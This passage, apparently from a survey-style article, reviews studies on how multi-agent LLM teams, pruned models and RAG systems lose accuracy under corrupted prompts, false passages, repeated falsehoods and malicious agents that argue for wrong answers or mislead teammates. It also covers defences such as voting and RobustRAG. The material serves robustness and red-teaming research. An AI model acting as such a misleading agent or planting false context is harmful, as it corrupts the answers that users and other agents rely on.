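| 40 | 29.9 |
| 60 | 22.7 |

Corrupting the first 20% of lines removed about 40% of the original accuracy. If each further 20% had removed the same share of what was left, accuracy would have fallen to about 24% with 40% of lines corrupted and 14% with 60% corrupted. When the researchers corrupted only a fifth of the faulty agent's messages, raising the share of bad lines from 40% to 60% did not reduce accuracy further. Huang and colleagues suggest that other agents are more likely to notice a message full of errors and ask for a correction.

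Obvious errors were also easier to repair than subtle ones. Syntax errors, which break the rules of the programming language, lowered average accuracy to 47.8%, while errors in the code's logic lowered it to 39.1%. In the Self-collaboration system, which runs its code through a compiler, syntax errors lowered accuracy only from 76.2% to 75.6%, while logic errors lowered it to 40.9%.

In one conversation, an inserted error even helped. When one agent asked its partner to correct a faulty Fibonacci program, the partner fixed both the inserted bug and an older one that neither agent had noticed before.

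### Pruned models and the accumulation hypothesis

The idea that errors accumulate also appears in work on pruning. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed about a quarter of the layers of Llama 2 7B. Its score on XSum, a test of one-sentence news summaries, fell from 19.4 to 0.7, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 45.4% to 44.0%. The researchers suggested that accumulated errors caused the drop on XSum but did not test this. The XSum score of the larger Llama 2 13B fell only from 23.5 to 17.6.

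Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from three newer models. Accuracy on GSM8K and HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, collapsed when they removed certain layers, while XSum scores stayed largely stable. This resembles the results of Huang and colleagues, with large losses in code and mathematics and a small loss in a free-form task with more lenient scoring.

The pattern did not always hold when the researchers removed a quarter of the layers, even after they retrained the models on answers from the intact versions. The table gives the percentage of its original score that each model kept. The multiple-choice column is an average of seven tests.

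| Model | Layers removed | Multiple choice | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Least active | 81 | 33 | 28 | 86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Least active | 90 | 76 | 63 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Last | 90 | 63 | 56 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | Least active | 82 | 40 | 51 | 7 |

Here, the least active layers are those that change the model's internal representation of the text least. Qwen's summaries held up well after pruning, but those from Mistral and one version of Llama failed almost completely. Summaries are short and their scores don't require every word to be right, so neither length nor all-or-nothing scoring can explain these failures. One possible cause is that pruned models sometimes keep writing after giving a valid answer, which may spoil a summary but leave a correct number or program intact.

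Shrestha and colleagues tested the accumulation hypothesis more directly with sums of single-digit numbers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. In one version, they checked only whether Qwen gave the highest probability to the correct digit. In the other, Qwen wrote its answer freely.

| State of the model | One-token accuracy (%) | Free-form accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96 | 80 |
| Pruned | 37 | 22 |
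| Pruned and retrained | 74 | 59 |

The intact model scored 16 points lower when it wrote freely, so longer answers did add errors. But pruning lowered the score by 59 points in the one-token version and 58 in the free-form version. If long answers had caused most of that loss, the one-token version should have lost much less, so pruning had made the individual steps worse.

The pruned model was also worse at a basic programming skill. Given a Python expression with one closing bracket missing, the intact model supplied the right bracket 85% of the time, and the pruned model 40%. A real program needs many brackets, so all-or-nothing scoring would magnify the loss. Accumulating errors can therefore make a drop in accuracy larger without having caused it.

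### Free-form writing or strict scoring

Strict scoring over many steps is a good explanation for why code tends to lose more accuracy than other free-form tasks, but it explains less of the gap between free-form and multiple-choice tasks. Some pruned models lost almost their entire XSum score while keeping more than 80% of their multiple-choice scores, and false information lowered one team's score by 25 points on Biographies, which probably gave partial credit. Having to write an answer can make a model more fragile whatever the scoring rule. Pruned models also tend to rank the right answer just below the top, which suggests the same thing.

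An evaluator can measure the effect of the scoring rule by grading the same answers twice, once all-or-nothing and once with partial credit. *OctoBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents follow instructions, uses a checklist for each task to calculate both the share of tasks in which the agent meets every requirement and the average share of requirements met. If interference lowered the first score much more than the second, the all-or-nothing rule would account for the difference.

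Partial credit works less well for unit tests, because each test runs the whole function rather than a single step. If the `incr_list` function subtracts one instead of adding it, it fails on every non-empty list. Credit for each test passed would then fall almost as far as the strict score, which is appropriate because the program is useless to the person who asked for it.

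## Corrupted and false text copied into the answer

A model that writes its own answer can copy corrupted text from the prompt into that answer. If the answer is a program, even a few stray spaces copied this way can stop the code from running. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, which leaves almost no room for copied corruption. False statements in the prompt, however, can lead a model to choose the wrong letter as easily as to write a wrong sentence.

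### Split words in code

The clearest case of copying comes from *Brittlebench*, where Romanou and colleagues tested two open-weight models on HumanEval and GSM8K. Word-level edits add typos or spaces, delete common words such as "the", and split or merge words. Padding puts extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at both ends of the prompt. Added context means a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase. These are the accuracies, in percent:

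| Model | Benchmark | Clean | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | HumanEval | 37.2 | 0.9 | 30.7 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | HumanEval | 47.6 | 1.8 | 36.8 | 40.2 |
| Qwen-32B | GSM8K | 65.1 | 50.2 | 20.5 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GSM8K | 53.8 | 50.5 | 49.2 | 65.6 |

After word-level edits to the prompt, almost none of the programs worked. Romanou and colleagues found that when the prompt contained split words, the models split words in their code too. One program included the line `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`. Without the stray spaces, this line would correctly return the decimal part of a number, such as 0.5 for 3.5. The spaces make it invalid Python, so the program fails every test.

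On six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging word-level edit lowered each of these models' accuracy by about 7.5 points on average. Across all eight models in the main experiment, the loss ranged from 6.5 to 9.4 points. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points and GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3, so the commercial models were not clearly more robust than the open ones.

The contrast is larger in a like-for-like comparison. The HumanEval scores seem to be averages over several edits, since 0.92% of 164 problems is about 1.5, and a single run would give a whole number. The multiple-choice figures are for the worst edit only. Averaged over all six word-level edits, the multiple-choice drop was 2.5 points for Qwen-32B and 3.8 for Llama-3.3-70B. Splitting words, the edit that produced the broken line of code, lowered their multiple-choice scores by only 0.5 and 2.4 points.

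Guessing explains little of the gap between multiple-choice and free-form tasks. The worst word-level edit removed about 13% of Qwen-32B's above-chance accuracy on the multiple-choice tests, where chance is roughly 25%, while word-level edits removed 98% of its accuracy on HumanEval.

The models could also write out their reasoning before answering a multiple-choice question, and may well have copied damaged words into it. This would not have lowered their scores, because the grader extracted only the letter from a marked final line.

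### Doubts about the HumanEval collapse

Both clean HumanEval scores are surprisingly low, given the 87% that other researchers cite for GPT-4o-mini. They probably reflect the test set-up more than the models' ability. Romanou and colleagues ran the standard version of HumanEval in a widely used testing package, without worked examples. A HumanEval prompt is an unfinished function, and a model trained for conversation may explain the solution or start the function again instead of continuing it. With a better set-up, both models would have had more accuracy to lose, so the drops of 36 and 46 points are poor estimates of the damage the edits can do.

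The prompt is also partly code, which makes edits riskier than in an ordinary question. The unit tests call the function by name, so if an edit misspells that name and the model copies the misspelling, the program fails even if the code is otherwise correct. If the grader joins the damaged opening of the function to the model's lines, the program can fail no matter what the model writes. The description of the HumanEval test does not specify whether the grader ran the original or the damaged opening, and the researchers checked only the multiple-choice edits for preserved meaning.

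Some of the collapse may therefore come from damage to the task itself. Researchers could measure how much by editing only the English description, not the code, or by removing the stray spaces from the models' programs and running them again.

### Free-form answers with little to copy

A GSM8K answer is a number, so a model can get it right without copying any corrupted words from the prompt. Word-level edits lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by only 3.2 points on GSM8K, compared with 45.7 on HumanEval. Its average GSM8K accuracy across the three kinds of edit was 55.1%, slightly higher than its clean score, so writing free-form answers does not by itself make a model vulnerable to surface noise.

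Qwen-32B was much less stable. Padding lowered its accuracy by 44.6 points on GSM8K, a larger drop than word-level edits caused on HumanEval. On the multiple-choice tests, the worst padding lowered its accuracy by only 5.4 points. Romanou and colleagues saw no obvious corruption in the GSM8K answers and concluded that the padding had made the model's reasoning unstable.

Faulty answer extraction could produce the same result. The clean GSM8K scores are far below the 93% to 96% that teams of GPT-4o-mini agents reached in Xie and colleagues' study. Added context also raised Llama's score by 11.8 points, and a persona or an emotional appeal is more likely to change how a model formats its answer than to improve its arithmetic. If padding made Qwen's answers harder to extract, the grader may have missed correct numbers.

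Multiple-choice tests have their own weaknesses. Putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered accuracy by 16.5 points for Qwen-8B and 21.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Typos lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 18.3 points when the prompt included worked examples and by 7.5 points when it did not. Some pairs of edits lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU accuracy by about 45%.

Typos can also lower accuracy by obscuring the question, whatever the answer format. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, mistyped 10% or 25% of the words in questions with short free-form answers. Three small models lost a lot of accuracy when they answered from memory, but recovered most of it when the prompt also contained the right passage, especially at the 10% level. Because the passage helped so much, typos copied into the answers can't have been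 the main problem.

### How a false statement enters an answer

A false statement leaves the text well formed, so the error it causes is harder to see than one caused by corrupted text. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) distinguishes syntax errors from library hallucinations, which conflict with the facts about existing software. A split variable name causes a syntax error, while an invented library is a library hallucination.

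A model that uses a nonexistent library usually imports it at the top of the program. Python can't find the library and stops before it reaches the rest of the code. A call to a made-up function in a real library may not fail until the program reaches that line, and a made-up parameter causes an error when the program tries to use it. On HumanEval, any of these errors can make the model fail the whole problem.

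In a biography, a falsehood usually spoils only the fact it concerns, but any part of the person's life can be misstated. A multiple-choice question usually tests one fact. If that fact is where a scientist earned a doctorate, a falsehood about the scientist's prizes won't affect the answer, but one about the doctorate might if the false university is among the options.

The way a prompt presents a falsehood also affects accuracy. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested the small model Minerva-7B on 25 facts, each with a matching falsehood in five different framings. The model got 18 of the 25 wrong when the prompt presupposed the falsehood, but between one and four wrong under each of the other framings. The question and the invitation to correct mistakes stayed the same, so the model must have stored most of these facts and failed to use them.

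This may put free-form tasks at a disadvantage. A request to write a program with a particular library presupposes that the library exists, and nothing in the task prompts the model to check. A multiple-choice question about the same library would require the model to decide whether it exists. However, the experiment did not compare answer formats and used only one small model.

### Whether listed options protect against falsehood

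Answer options limit which falsehoods can do harm, but they offer little protection when a falsehood supports a wrong one. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 959 questions, each with five options: the right answer, a wrong answer that the misleading passages supported, two other wrong answers and "Insufficient information".

A question might be about California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015. The correct passage gives that wage. The false passage gives the 2016 wage as if it applied to 2015. A third passage correctly gives the 2016 wage for 2016, but this doesn't answer the question. The last two passages therefore favour the same wrong option.

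The researchers tested six open-weight models and looked at questions that each model answered correctly without any passage. The table shows how often the models then switched to the wrong option that the misleading passage supported:

| Passages in the prompt | Switched to that option (%) |
|---|---|
| False passage only | 75.4 |
| True passage about another case only | 29.3 |
| False passage, then correct passage | 38.1 |
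| Correct passage, then false passage | 3.9 |

When given only the false passage, the models kept the right answer 18% of the time, although it was on the list and they had just chosen it without help. Adding the correct passage helped, but much less when the false one came first. The models also rarely abstained, choosing "Insufficient information" only 1.7% of the time when they had both passages.

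An instruction to use only applicable passages, and to abstain when they conflicted, raised that figure to 44.5%. But it also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when the prompt contained only the correct passage.

Some of the answers that the models abandoned were probably lucky guesses. On a subset of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues kept only those that a model answered correctly under three different orders of the options. The switching rate for false passages was still 58%, down from 71%. Among the Qwen3 models, the rate on the full set rose with size, from 64% at 8 billion parameters to 85% at 32 billion. The experiment did not include larger commercial models or models that reason before they answer.

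A false claim can change a model's answer even without a supporting passage. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) told four models that another source had chosen a particular wrong option. On MMLU-Pro, this claim alone could change answers that the models had got right under a neutral prompt.

*MisleadQA* has no version without options, so these results don't show that free-form answers would have fared better. The closest paired evidence is Pan and colleagues' experiment on poisoned memory, in which fabricated records misled agents almost equally often in both formats. The format may matter little once a falsehood favours a particular wrong answer.

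### Misinformation in free-form and two-option tasks

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) found larger accuracy losses on multiple-choice tasks than on a free-form one. They gave false passages to single agents and to teams whose members all tried to answer honestly. The free-form task consisted of factual questions that take several steps to answer. The multiple-choice tasks, each with two options, were WinoGrande, in which the model fills a gap in a sentence, and a set of moral judgments from the ETHICS benchmark.

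Three models answered the questions, and each of them also wrote a set of false passages, which makes nine combinations. These are the drops for single agents, calculated from the published figures:

| Task | Format | Average drop (points) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex Web Questions | Free-form | 19 | 12–26 |
| WinoGrande | Two options | 37 | 17–50 |
| ETHICS | Two options | 41 | 27–55 |

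The free-form task lost the least accuracy in all nine combinations. Accuracy fell mainly because of the claims in the passages rather than the extra text, since irrelevant or meaningless passages typically lowered it by at most six points.

The difference between the formats is harder to interpret, because the tasks also differ in subject. A question with two options has only one wrong answer, so any passage that misleads the model must lead it to that answer. The passages were also probably weaker on the free-form task. Two judge models agreed that only 27% of the free-form passages both contradicted the right answer and supported a wrong one, compared with 37% on ETHICS. On WinoGrande, 48% met a looser standard.

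Xie and colleagues, however, found the opposite when a malicious agent spread false information: accuracy fell more on free-form tasks than on multiple-choice ones. This may be because Becker and colleagues used passages written to lead to a wrong answer, while a general falsehood in a team discussion may not favour any of the listed options.

A one-sentence warning that extra information might be unreliable can reduce the damage. In teams whose members had all read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 or 28 points, depending on how the team reached its decision. Every combination of model and task showed a clear gain except Llama-3.3 on the free-form questions. The warning had no significant effect when the passage was true.

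### Repeating a false answer

An attacker who fails to persuade a model with one false statement might try repeating it. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, showed that this has a limit. They compared the score of the false answer with the score of the model's original answer after N repetitions:

g(N) = score of the false answer − score of the original answer

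The model prefers the false answer when g(N) is positive. Hu and colleagues proved that g(N) settles at a fixed value as the number of copies, N, grows, under idealised conditions that include unlimited prompt length. The attention layers take a weighted average over the prompt, so the thousandth copy of a sentence barely changes the result. If the final value is positive, enough repetition makes the model give the false answer. If it is negative, the model gives its original answer once N is large enough, even if it gave the false one at some smaller N.

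The researchers tested six small models on the multiple-choice set OpenBookQA and on two sets of open questions, Mintaka and SimpleQA. On all three sets, most layers had settled after 1,000 repetitions. On a separate set of cases where repetition might turn a right answer wrong, the sign of the estimated final value predicted the outcome about 80% of the time.

Hu and colleagues did not report how often answers changed in each format, so their experiment can't show whether multiple-choice options make a model harder to persuade. Some answers changed almost immediately and others only after many repetitions of a falsehood, so a robustness test that states each falsehood once will miss some answers that a persistent attacker could change.

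## Voting and other ways of combining several agents' answers

An error that misleads one agent in a team does harm only if it reaches the team's final answer. On a multiple-choice question, the team can count the votes for each option, and the other agents usually outvote a single wrong one. Teams can rarely count votes on free-form answers such as programs or biographies, so they have to combine the answers another way, and an error is more likely to reach the final answer.

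### Answers that a team can count

Suppose several agents each write HumanEval's `incr_list` function. One returns `[i + 1 for i in l]`, another returns `list(map(lambda x: x + 1, l))`, and a third builds the new list in a loop. All three programs are correct, but no two match, so each gets one vote. An incorrect program that subtracts one also gets one vote and ties with each of them. Biographies vary even more, since two accurate ones may mention different facts.

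The team can merge the answers or choose one of them. If it merges them by taking one part of the program from each agent, a single planted error can break the whole program. If it chooses one of five programs at random, it picks the attacker's one time in five. A careful reviewer would choose better, but the attacker can try to persuade the reviewer.

Some free-form answers are easy to count as votes. A GSM8K answer is a number, so agents who agree will give the same one. A team that can run code could also group programs by their outputs. All three correct versions of `incr_list` turn [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 4], so they would count as three votes for the same answer. This method compares the programs only on the inputs the team tries, and it requires a safe place to run untrusted code.

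In Xie and colleagues' experiment, false information lowered the decentralised team's score by 29 points on both GSM8K and HumanEval, but by 9 points on MMLU. The team voted on its answers, and a vote on GSM8K's numbers should work about as well as a vote on MMLU's letters. This suggests that how easily answers can be counted is not the main reason for the difference.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

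Under a strict majority rule, an answer wins only if more than half of the agents give it. Suppose that five honest agents are each right 85% of the time and that their votes are independent. The team is right when at least three of them are right, which has the probability

10(0.85)³(0.15)² + 5(0.85)⁴(0.15) + (0.85)⁵ ≈ 0.138 + 0.392 + 0.444 ≈ 0.97.

If one of the five always votes for a wrong answer, at least three of the other four must be right:

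4(0.85)³(0.15) + (0.85)⁴ ≈ 0.368 + 0.522 = 0.89.

The attacker costs the team eight points, but the team still does better than one honest agent alone. Choosing one of the five answers at random gives much less protection:

| Agents that always answer wrongly | Majority vote (%) | Random choice of one answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 85 |
| 1 | 89 | 68 |
| 2 | 61 | 51 |

Many teams accept the most popular answer even without a majority, which helps when the wrong votes are split. Suppose every agent that answers wrongly, including the attacker, picks one of three wrong options at random, and the team breaks ties at random. A team of five with one attacker would be right about 94% of the time. In practice, some wrong options attract more votes than others, so accuracy would probably be lower.

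Larger teams should be less vulnerable to a single attacker. Under a strict majority rule, the same calculation gives an expected accuracy of 72% for three agents, 89% for five and 95% for seven when one of them is an attacker.

The benefit of combining votes depends on the votes being independent. Agents that run on the same model tend to fail on the same questions, and when they do, a second vote adds little to the first. If the average correlation between votes is ρ, n votes carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five votes are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes.

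Correlation between the honest agents' answers does not by itself help an attacker that can only vote. If the four honest agents always gave the same answer, the team would be right 85% of the time with or without the attacker. The danger comes from the attacker's messages, which can change how the honest agents vote.

### How discussion changes the votes

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, measured this in teams of three agents, one of which argued for a wrong answer. All three first answered a multiple-choice question separately. In two further rounds, they read one another's answers and could revise their own. These are the results on MMLU for GPT-3.5, in percent:

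| Round | Average accuracy of the honest agents | Accuracy of the majority vote | Other agents giving the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.6 | 55.6 | 32.5 |
| 2 | 52.7 | 43.4 | 34.7 |
| 3 | 33.5 | 26.0 | 60.0 |

Accuracy fell by almost 30 points after the first round because the honest agents changed their answers. The attacker's own vote can't explain the fall, since it had a vote from the first round. Most of the honest agents had adopted the attacker's answer by the end, so they were not guessing, even though the final accuracy of 26% is close to the chance level.

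The votes were probably not independent even before the discussion. If they had been, both honest agents would have been right on only 38% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on 55.6%. Ties and the attacker's answers, 18% of which were correct in the first round, account for some of the difference. Two copies of one model are also likely to get the same questions right and wrong.

GPT-4o, a newer model, resisted the same attack much better. Its majority-vote accuracy on MMLU fell only from 81% to 75%, and the honest agents moved away from the attacker's answer over the three rounds. Longer discussions did not protect against the attack. When Amayuelas and colleagues ran debates of up to nine rounds on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, agents that had switched to a wrong answer did not switch back.

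Newer models can still be vulnerable to a skilled persuader. In *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one agent trained to mislead its team cut accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 69% to 25%, even though only the three honest agents' votes counted. Training the honest agents to resist largely removed the effect.

Discussion makes votes less independent even when every agent is honest. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared teams that debated with teams whose agents reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. Each team had three copies of one small open-weight model. Debate improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over a vote on the first answers, but it made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than reconsidering alone did. In debates of up to twelve rounds, the three agents came close to being equivalent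 to a single independent opinion.

The agents often settled on a new answer as soon as they had read the others' messages. Batra and colleagues forced them to answer at that point. In cases where Qwen3.5-9B later changed its answer, the forced answer already matched the new one 65% of the time, compared with 22% when the model reconsidered alone. The reasoning an agent writes after reading a false message may therefore do little to catch the error.

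*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why accuracy can peak early in a debate and then decline. Useful criticism improves the agents' answers, but by less in each round. Meanwhile, the agents read increasingly similar text, which makes their answers more alike and the vote less useful.

The answer most agents hold at the start also affects the outcome. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time, while weaker models tended to adopt a wrong majority's answer. Using a mix of models may help correct wrong majorities. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), Ferreira, Liu and Zheng found that teams of different models overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of identical models.

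A mixed team can also lose accuracy because of its weaker members. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten teams of three honest agents, built from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. The worst result came from a team of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents, whose MMLU accuracy fell from 40% to 28% after debate.

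Averaged over the ten teams, debate among honest agents lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and the five-option CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, which has free-form answers, accuracy rose by 0.3 points. Perhaps this is because agents can check each other's arithmetic by redoing it but can't check claims about history or law that way.

### Team structure

A team's structure determines which agents read a false message and which can reject it. In an experiment by Xie and colleagues, false information lowered the HumanEval score by 29 points in the decentralised team, 11 in the centralised team and 10 in the layered team. They suggest that falsehoods spread freely among equals, while a coordinator limits the influence of the other agents and a validator can correct their work.

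The HumanEval figures alone are modest evidence for this, because the 18-point difference between the decentralised and centralised teams has a standard error of about nine points. Biographies gives better evidence. The three teams lost 25, 11 and 11 points on it, and the standard error of the difference is about four points. On MMLU they lost 9, 6 and 8 points, so the team's structure hardly mattered.

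However, a final check did not always protect the team. On GSM8K, the layered team lost 21 points to false information, compared with 9 for the centralised team.

The decentralised team also had more discussion, using about 5,900 tokens per HumanEval problem without an attack, compared with 3,400 for the centralised team and 1,700 for the layered team. The extra discussion may have helped when no agent was malicious, since the decentralised team had the highest clean accuracy, at 84%. But it also gave a malicious agent more chances to influence the others. The experiment can't separate the effect of more discussion from that of having a coordinator or validator.

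A coordinator also creates a single point of failure. The centralised team's 11-point loss is an average over cases in which the attacker was the coordinator and cases in which it was not. Xie and colleagues warn that a malicious coordinator could make the system highly vulnerable, but they did not report the two cases separately. Evaluators should report both, because a severe failure in one may not be visible in the average.

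### Team size

On HumanEval, Xie and colleagues found that one attacker did more damage in a larger team, the opposite of what would be expected from the voting arithmetic. Their teams were decentralised and had two rounds of discussion, and the attacker presented the task as a different one. When the team grew from three agents to six, accuracy fell from 56% to 31%, even though the attacker's share of the team fell from a third to a sixth. In teams of three, accuracy also fell as the number of rounds rose from one to four.

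One possible explanation is that honest agents that accept the wrong version of the task repeat it to the others. In a larger team, each agent then reads more messages supporting the wrong task, mostly from honest agents. Agents that pass on an attacker's message add to its influence instead of outnumbering it, as independent voters can.

Xie and colleagues do not describe a matching test of larger teams without an attacker, so some of the fall may have another cause. But larger teams do not generally do worse. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), which had no attacker, going from two agents to six raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 66.6% to 70.2% on MathVista, which combines mathematics with images. Extra rounds of debate helped little.

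Amayuelas and colleagues also tested teams of two to six agents, each with one attacker. On TruthfulQA, larger teams were more accurate overall, although their accuracy fell from round to round. Extra honest votes apparently helped when the team could count answers, even though the attacker kept persuading other agents. The two experiments used different attacks and models, so they don't prove that team size helps on multiple-choice tests and hurts on programming.

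Larger teams can also lose accuracy for a technical reason that looks like a successful attack. Every agent's messages add to the text that the others must read, and this text can exceed the limit on how much a model can process at once. Ferreira and colleagues found that some models then returned empty answers, which the grader marked wrong. Qwen3.5-27B scored 24% on the science test GPQA with a limit of about 16,000 tokens and 82% with about 131,000. Anyone who tests larger teams or longer discussions should therefore count the empty answers before attributing errors to the attack.

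### Combining free-form answers with a guarantee

A team of agents can keep its answers independent by producing them separately and combining them only at the end. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant passages and gives them to a model along with the question. An attacker may have planted one of these passages. The paper's method, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only one of the answers.

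For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a vote, with one vote per retrieved passage. Suppose it retrieves ten passages and an attacker controls one. If the leading option is ahead of the next by more than one vote among the other nine, the attacker can't change the result, whatever the attacker's passage contains.

Free-form answers need another method, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG can extract keywords from each answer and count how many answers contain each one. It then discards the rare keywords and asks the model to answer the question from the rest, without the passages. If one false passage names Mount Fuji, "Fuji" appears in only one answer and is discarded.

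Keywords lose too much information for longer text, so RobustRAG can also combine the answers while the model is writing them. At each step, the model calculates the probabilities of the next token separately for each passage, and RobustRAG adds them up. A probability can't exceed one, so a single passage can add at most one to any token's total. If the leading token is far enough ahead, RobustRAG writes it. Otherwise, it writes the token that the model would choose without any passages, which an attacker can't influence directly.

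Xiang and colleagues calculated the lowest score that any attacker controlling one of ten passages could cause. They also ran two attacks, one with planted instructions and one with false information. The table shows the results for the small model Mistral-7B. The first two rows are percentages of correct answers, and the biography scores are a judge model's ratings from 0 to 100.

| Task | How RobustRAG combined the answers | Clean score | Guaranteed score | Score under the worse of the two attacks |
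|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Vote | 81 | 71 | Not reported |
| Short answers | Keywords | 71 | 38 | 72 |
| Biographies | Keywords | 65 | 47 | 62 |
| Biographies | Token by token | 71 | 46 | 70 |

(The last guaranteed score is an estimate, because Xiang and colleagues checked only a sample of the possible biographies in some cases.)

The multiple-choice and short-answer questions came from the same collection of questions about current events, so the comparison is fairly close. The guaranteed score was 10 points below the clean score for multiple choice and 33 points below it for short answers. For Llama 2, the gaps were 9 and 30 points.

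Much of the difference may come from how hard it is to prove a guarantee for free text. An attacker can decide whether keywords with middling counts are kept, so the proof has to cover every combination of those keywords. When a question had more than about 15 such keywords, Xiang and colleagues stopped the proof and counted the guaranteed score as zero. Neither of the two attacks lowered accuracy on short answers. The lowest score that a better attack could cause is between 38% and 72%.

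By comparison, the two attacks cut an ordinary RAG system's accuracy on short answers from 69% to 5% and 16%. So if a system combines free-form answers carefully, they can be about as robust against known attacks as multiple-choice answers, though the guarantee is weaker.

Mistral-7B scored 59 when it wrote biographies without any documents, higher than either guaranteed score in the table, so someone who cared only about the worst case would do better to ignore the documents. RobustRAG also lowered the quality of clean biographies, for which ordinary RAG scored 78.

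For every task, the guarantee disappears if the attacker controls half the passages, and the method does not suit questions that require facts from several passages. Xiang and colleagues did not test it on programs. Keywords would help little there, because a program depends on the exact order of its parts.

The same approach could protect a team of agents, with one agent in place of each passage. Each agent would have to finish its answer before reading the others'. If the agents discussed the question first, one attacker could influence every answer, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

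### Separate drafts compared with debate

Agents seem to lose little accuracy when they don't discuss their answers. Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models, all of them honest, in teams of three that debated for three rounds. They compared each team's nine answers with nine separate answers from the same model. Debate scored 76.5% on MMLU and 91.2% on GSM8K, while a vote on the separate answers scored 76.8% and 91.0%. On CommonsenseQA, the vote scored 2.3 points higher. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because the agents read one another's messages.

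Separate writing had a much larger advantage in biographies. The models wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists, and judge models checked each claim against a reference article. Ferreira and colleagues measured claim precision, the share of correct claims among those the article either supported or contradicted. Precision was 54.6% for a single biography, 55.6% after debate and 64.6% when nine separately written biographies were pooled.

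Ferreira and colleagues pooled the nine biographies by scoring all their claims as one set. They did not merge the biographies into a better text, so a reader would not receive a biography with 64.6% precision. Pooling does not correct any claims, but it gives more weight to drafts with many claims and less to an unusually poor one. The researchers acknowledge that this explains part of the advantage. They consider the comparison with debate more reliable than the one with a single biography, because the debate score also pools several texts, though only three per person.

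A team could go further and keep only the claims that several separate drafts share, as RobustRAG does with keywords. An attacker who controlled one draft could not add a false claim alone. However, the biography would lose any true fact that only one draft mentioned and keep any mistake the honest agents shared. Ferreira and colleagues did not test this method, so it is unknown how much accuracy it would preserve under attack.

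## Attacks that hurt multiple-choice tests more

A list of options makes votes easy to count, but it also lets an attacker reorder the options, make a wrong one more confusing, remove the right one, or argue for a wrong one. A free-form task has no list to edit, so most of these attacks have no free-form equivalent.

### Option order and letter preference

Reordering the options changes only which letter stands for which answer, so a model that chose purely by content would give the same answer in any order. But many models also favour certain letters regardless of content, and this preference can decide the answer when a model scores two options about equally.

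Suppose that, based on content alone, a model would give the right option a probability of 45% and a wrong one 40%. Their token scores would differ by ln(45/40), or about 0.12. If labeling an option A adds 0.3 to its score, the model picks the wrong option whenever that option is labeled A. With probabilities of 90% and 5%, the scores would differ by 2.9, and the same preference for A would not change the answer.

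*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) measured how often reordering the options changed a model's answer, using 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks. The researchers rotated the options so that each one appeared once at every letter, and counted a question as flipping if the model's chosen option changed. A model that answers A in all four rotations flips, because A holds a different option each time. Flips were most common when the two leading options had similar probabilities. Given one question that flipped and one that didn't, the gap between those two probabilities was enough to identify the one that flipped about 85% of the time.

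On benchmarks with at least three options, accuracy varied by 16.7 points on average depending on which letter held the right answer. In 15.4% of comparisons between two models, which model scored higher also depended on that letter.

The share of answers that go to each letter doesn't determine how many questions flip. Suppose 40% of a model's four-option questions flip, and 40% of its answers to those questions are A. Its answers to the other questions are spread evenly over the letters across the rotations, so it picks A 31% of the time overall. That share would be the same if only 20% of the questions flipped and 55% of its answers to them were A. The flip rate is more useful for a robustness test because accuracy in two rotations can't differ by more than that rate, which is 40 points in the first case and 20 in the second.

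Ok and colleagues also compared two corrections. Dividing out a model's estimated letter preference narrowed the 16.7-point range to 9.6 but barely affected the flip rate or the ranking changes. Combining the probabilities from each answer order with those from its reverse narrowed the range to 8.2 points and reduced the ranking changes to 10.6%. But many of the answers that became stable were wrong. The share of questions that models got wrong in every rotation rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by only 2.8.

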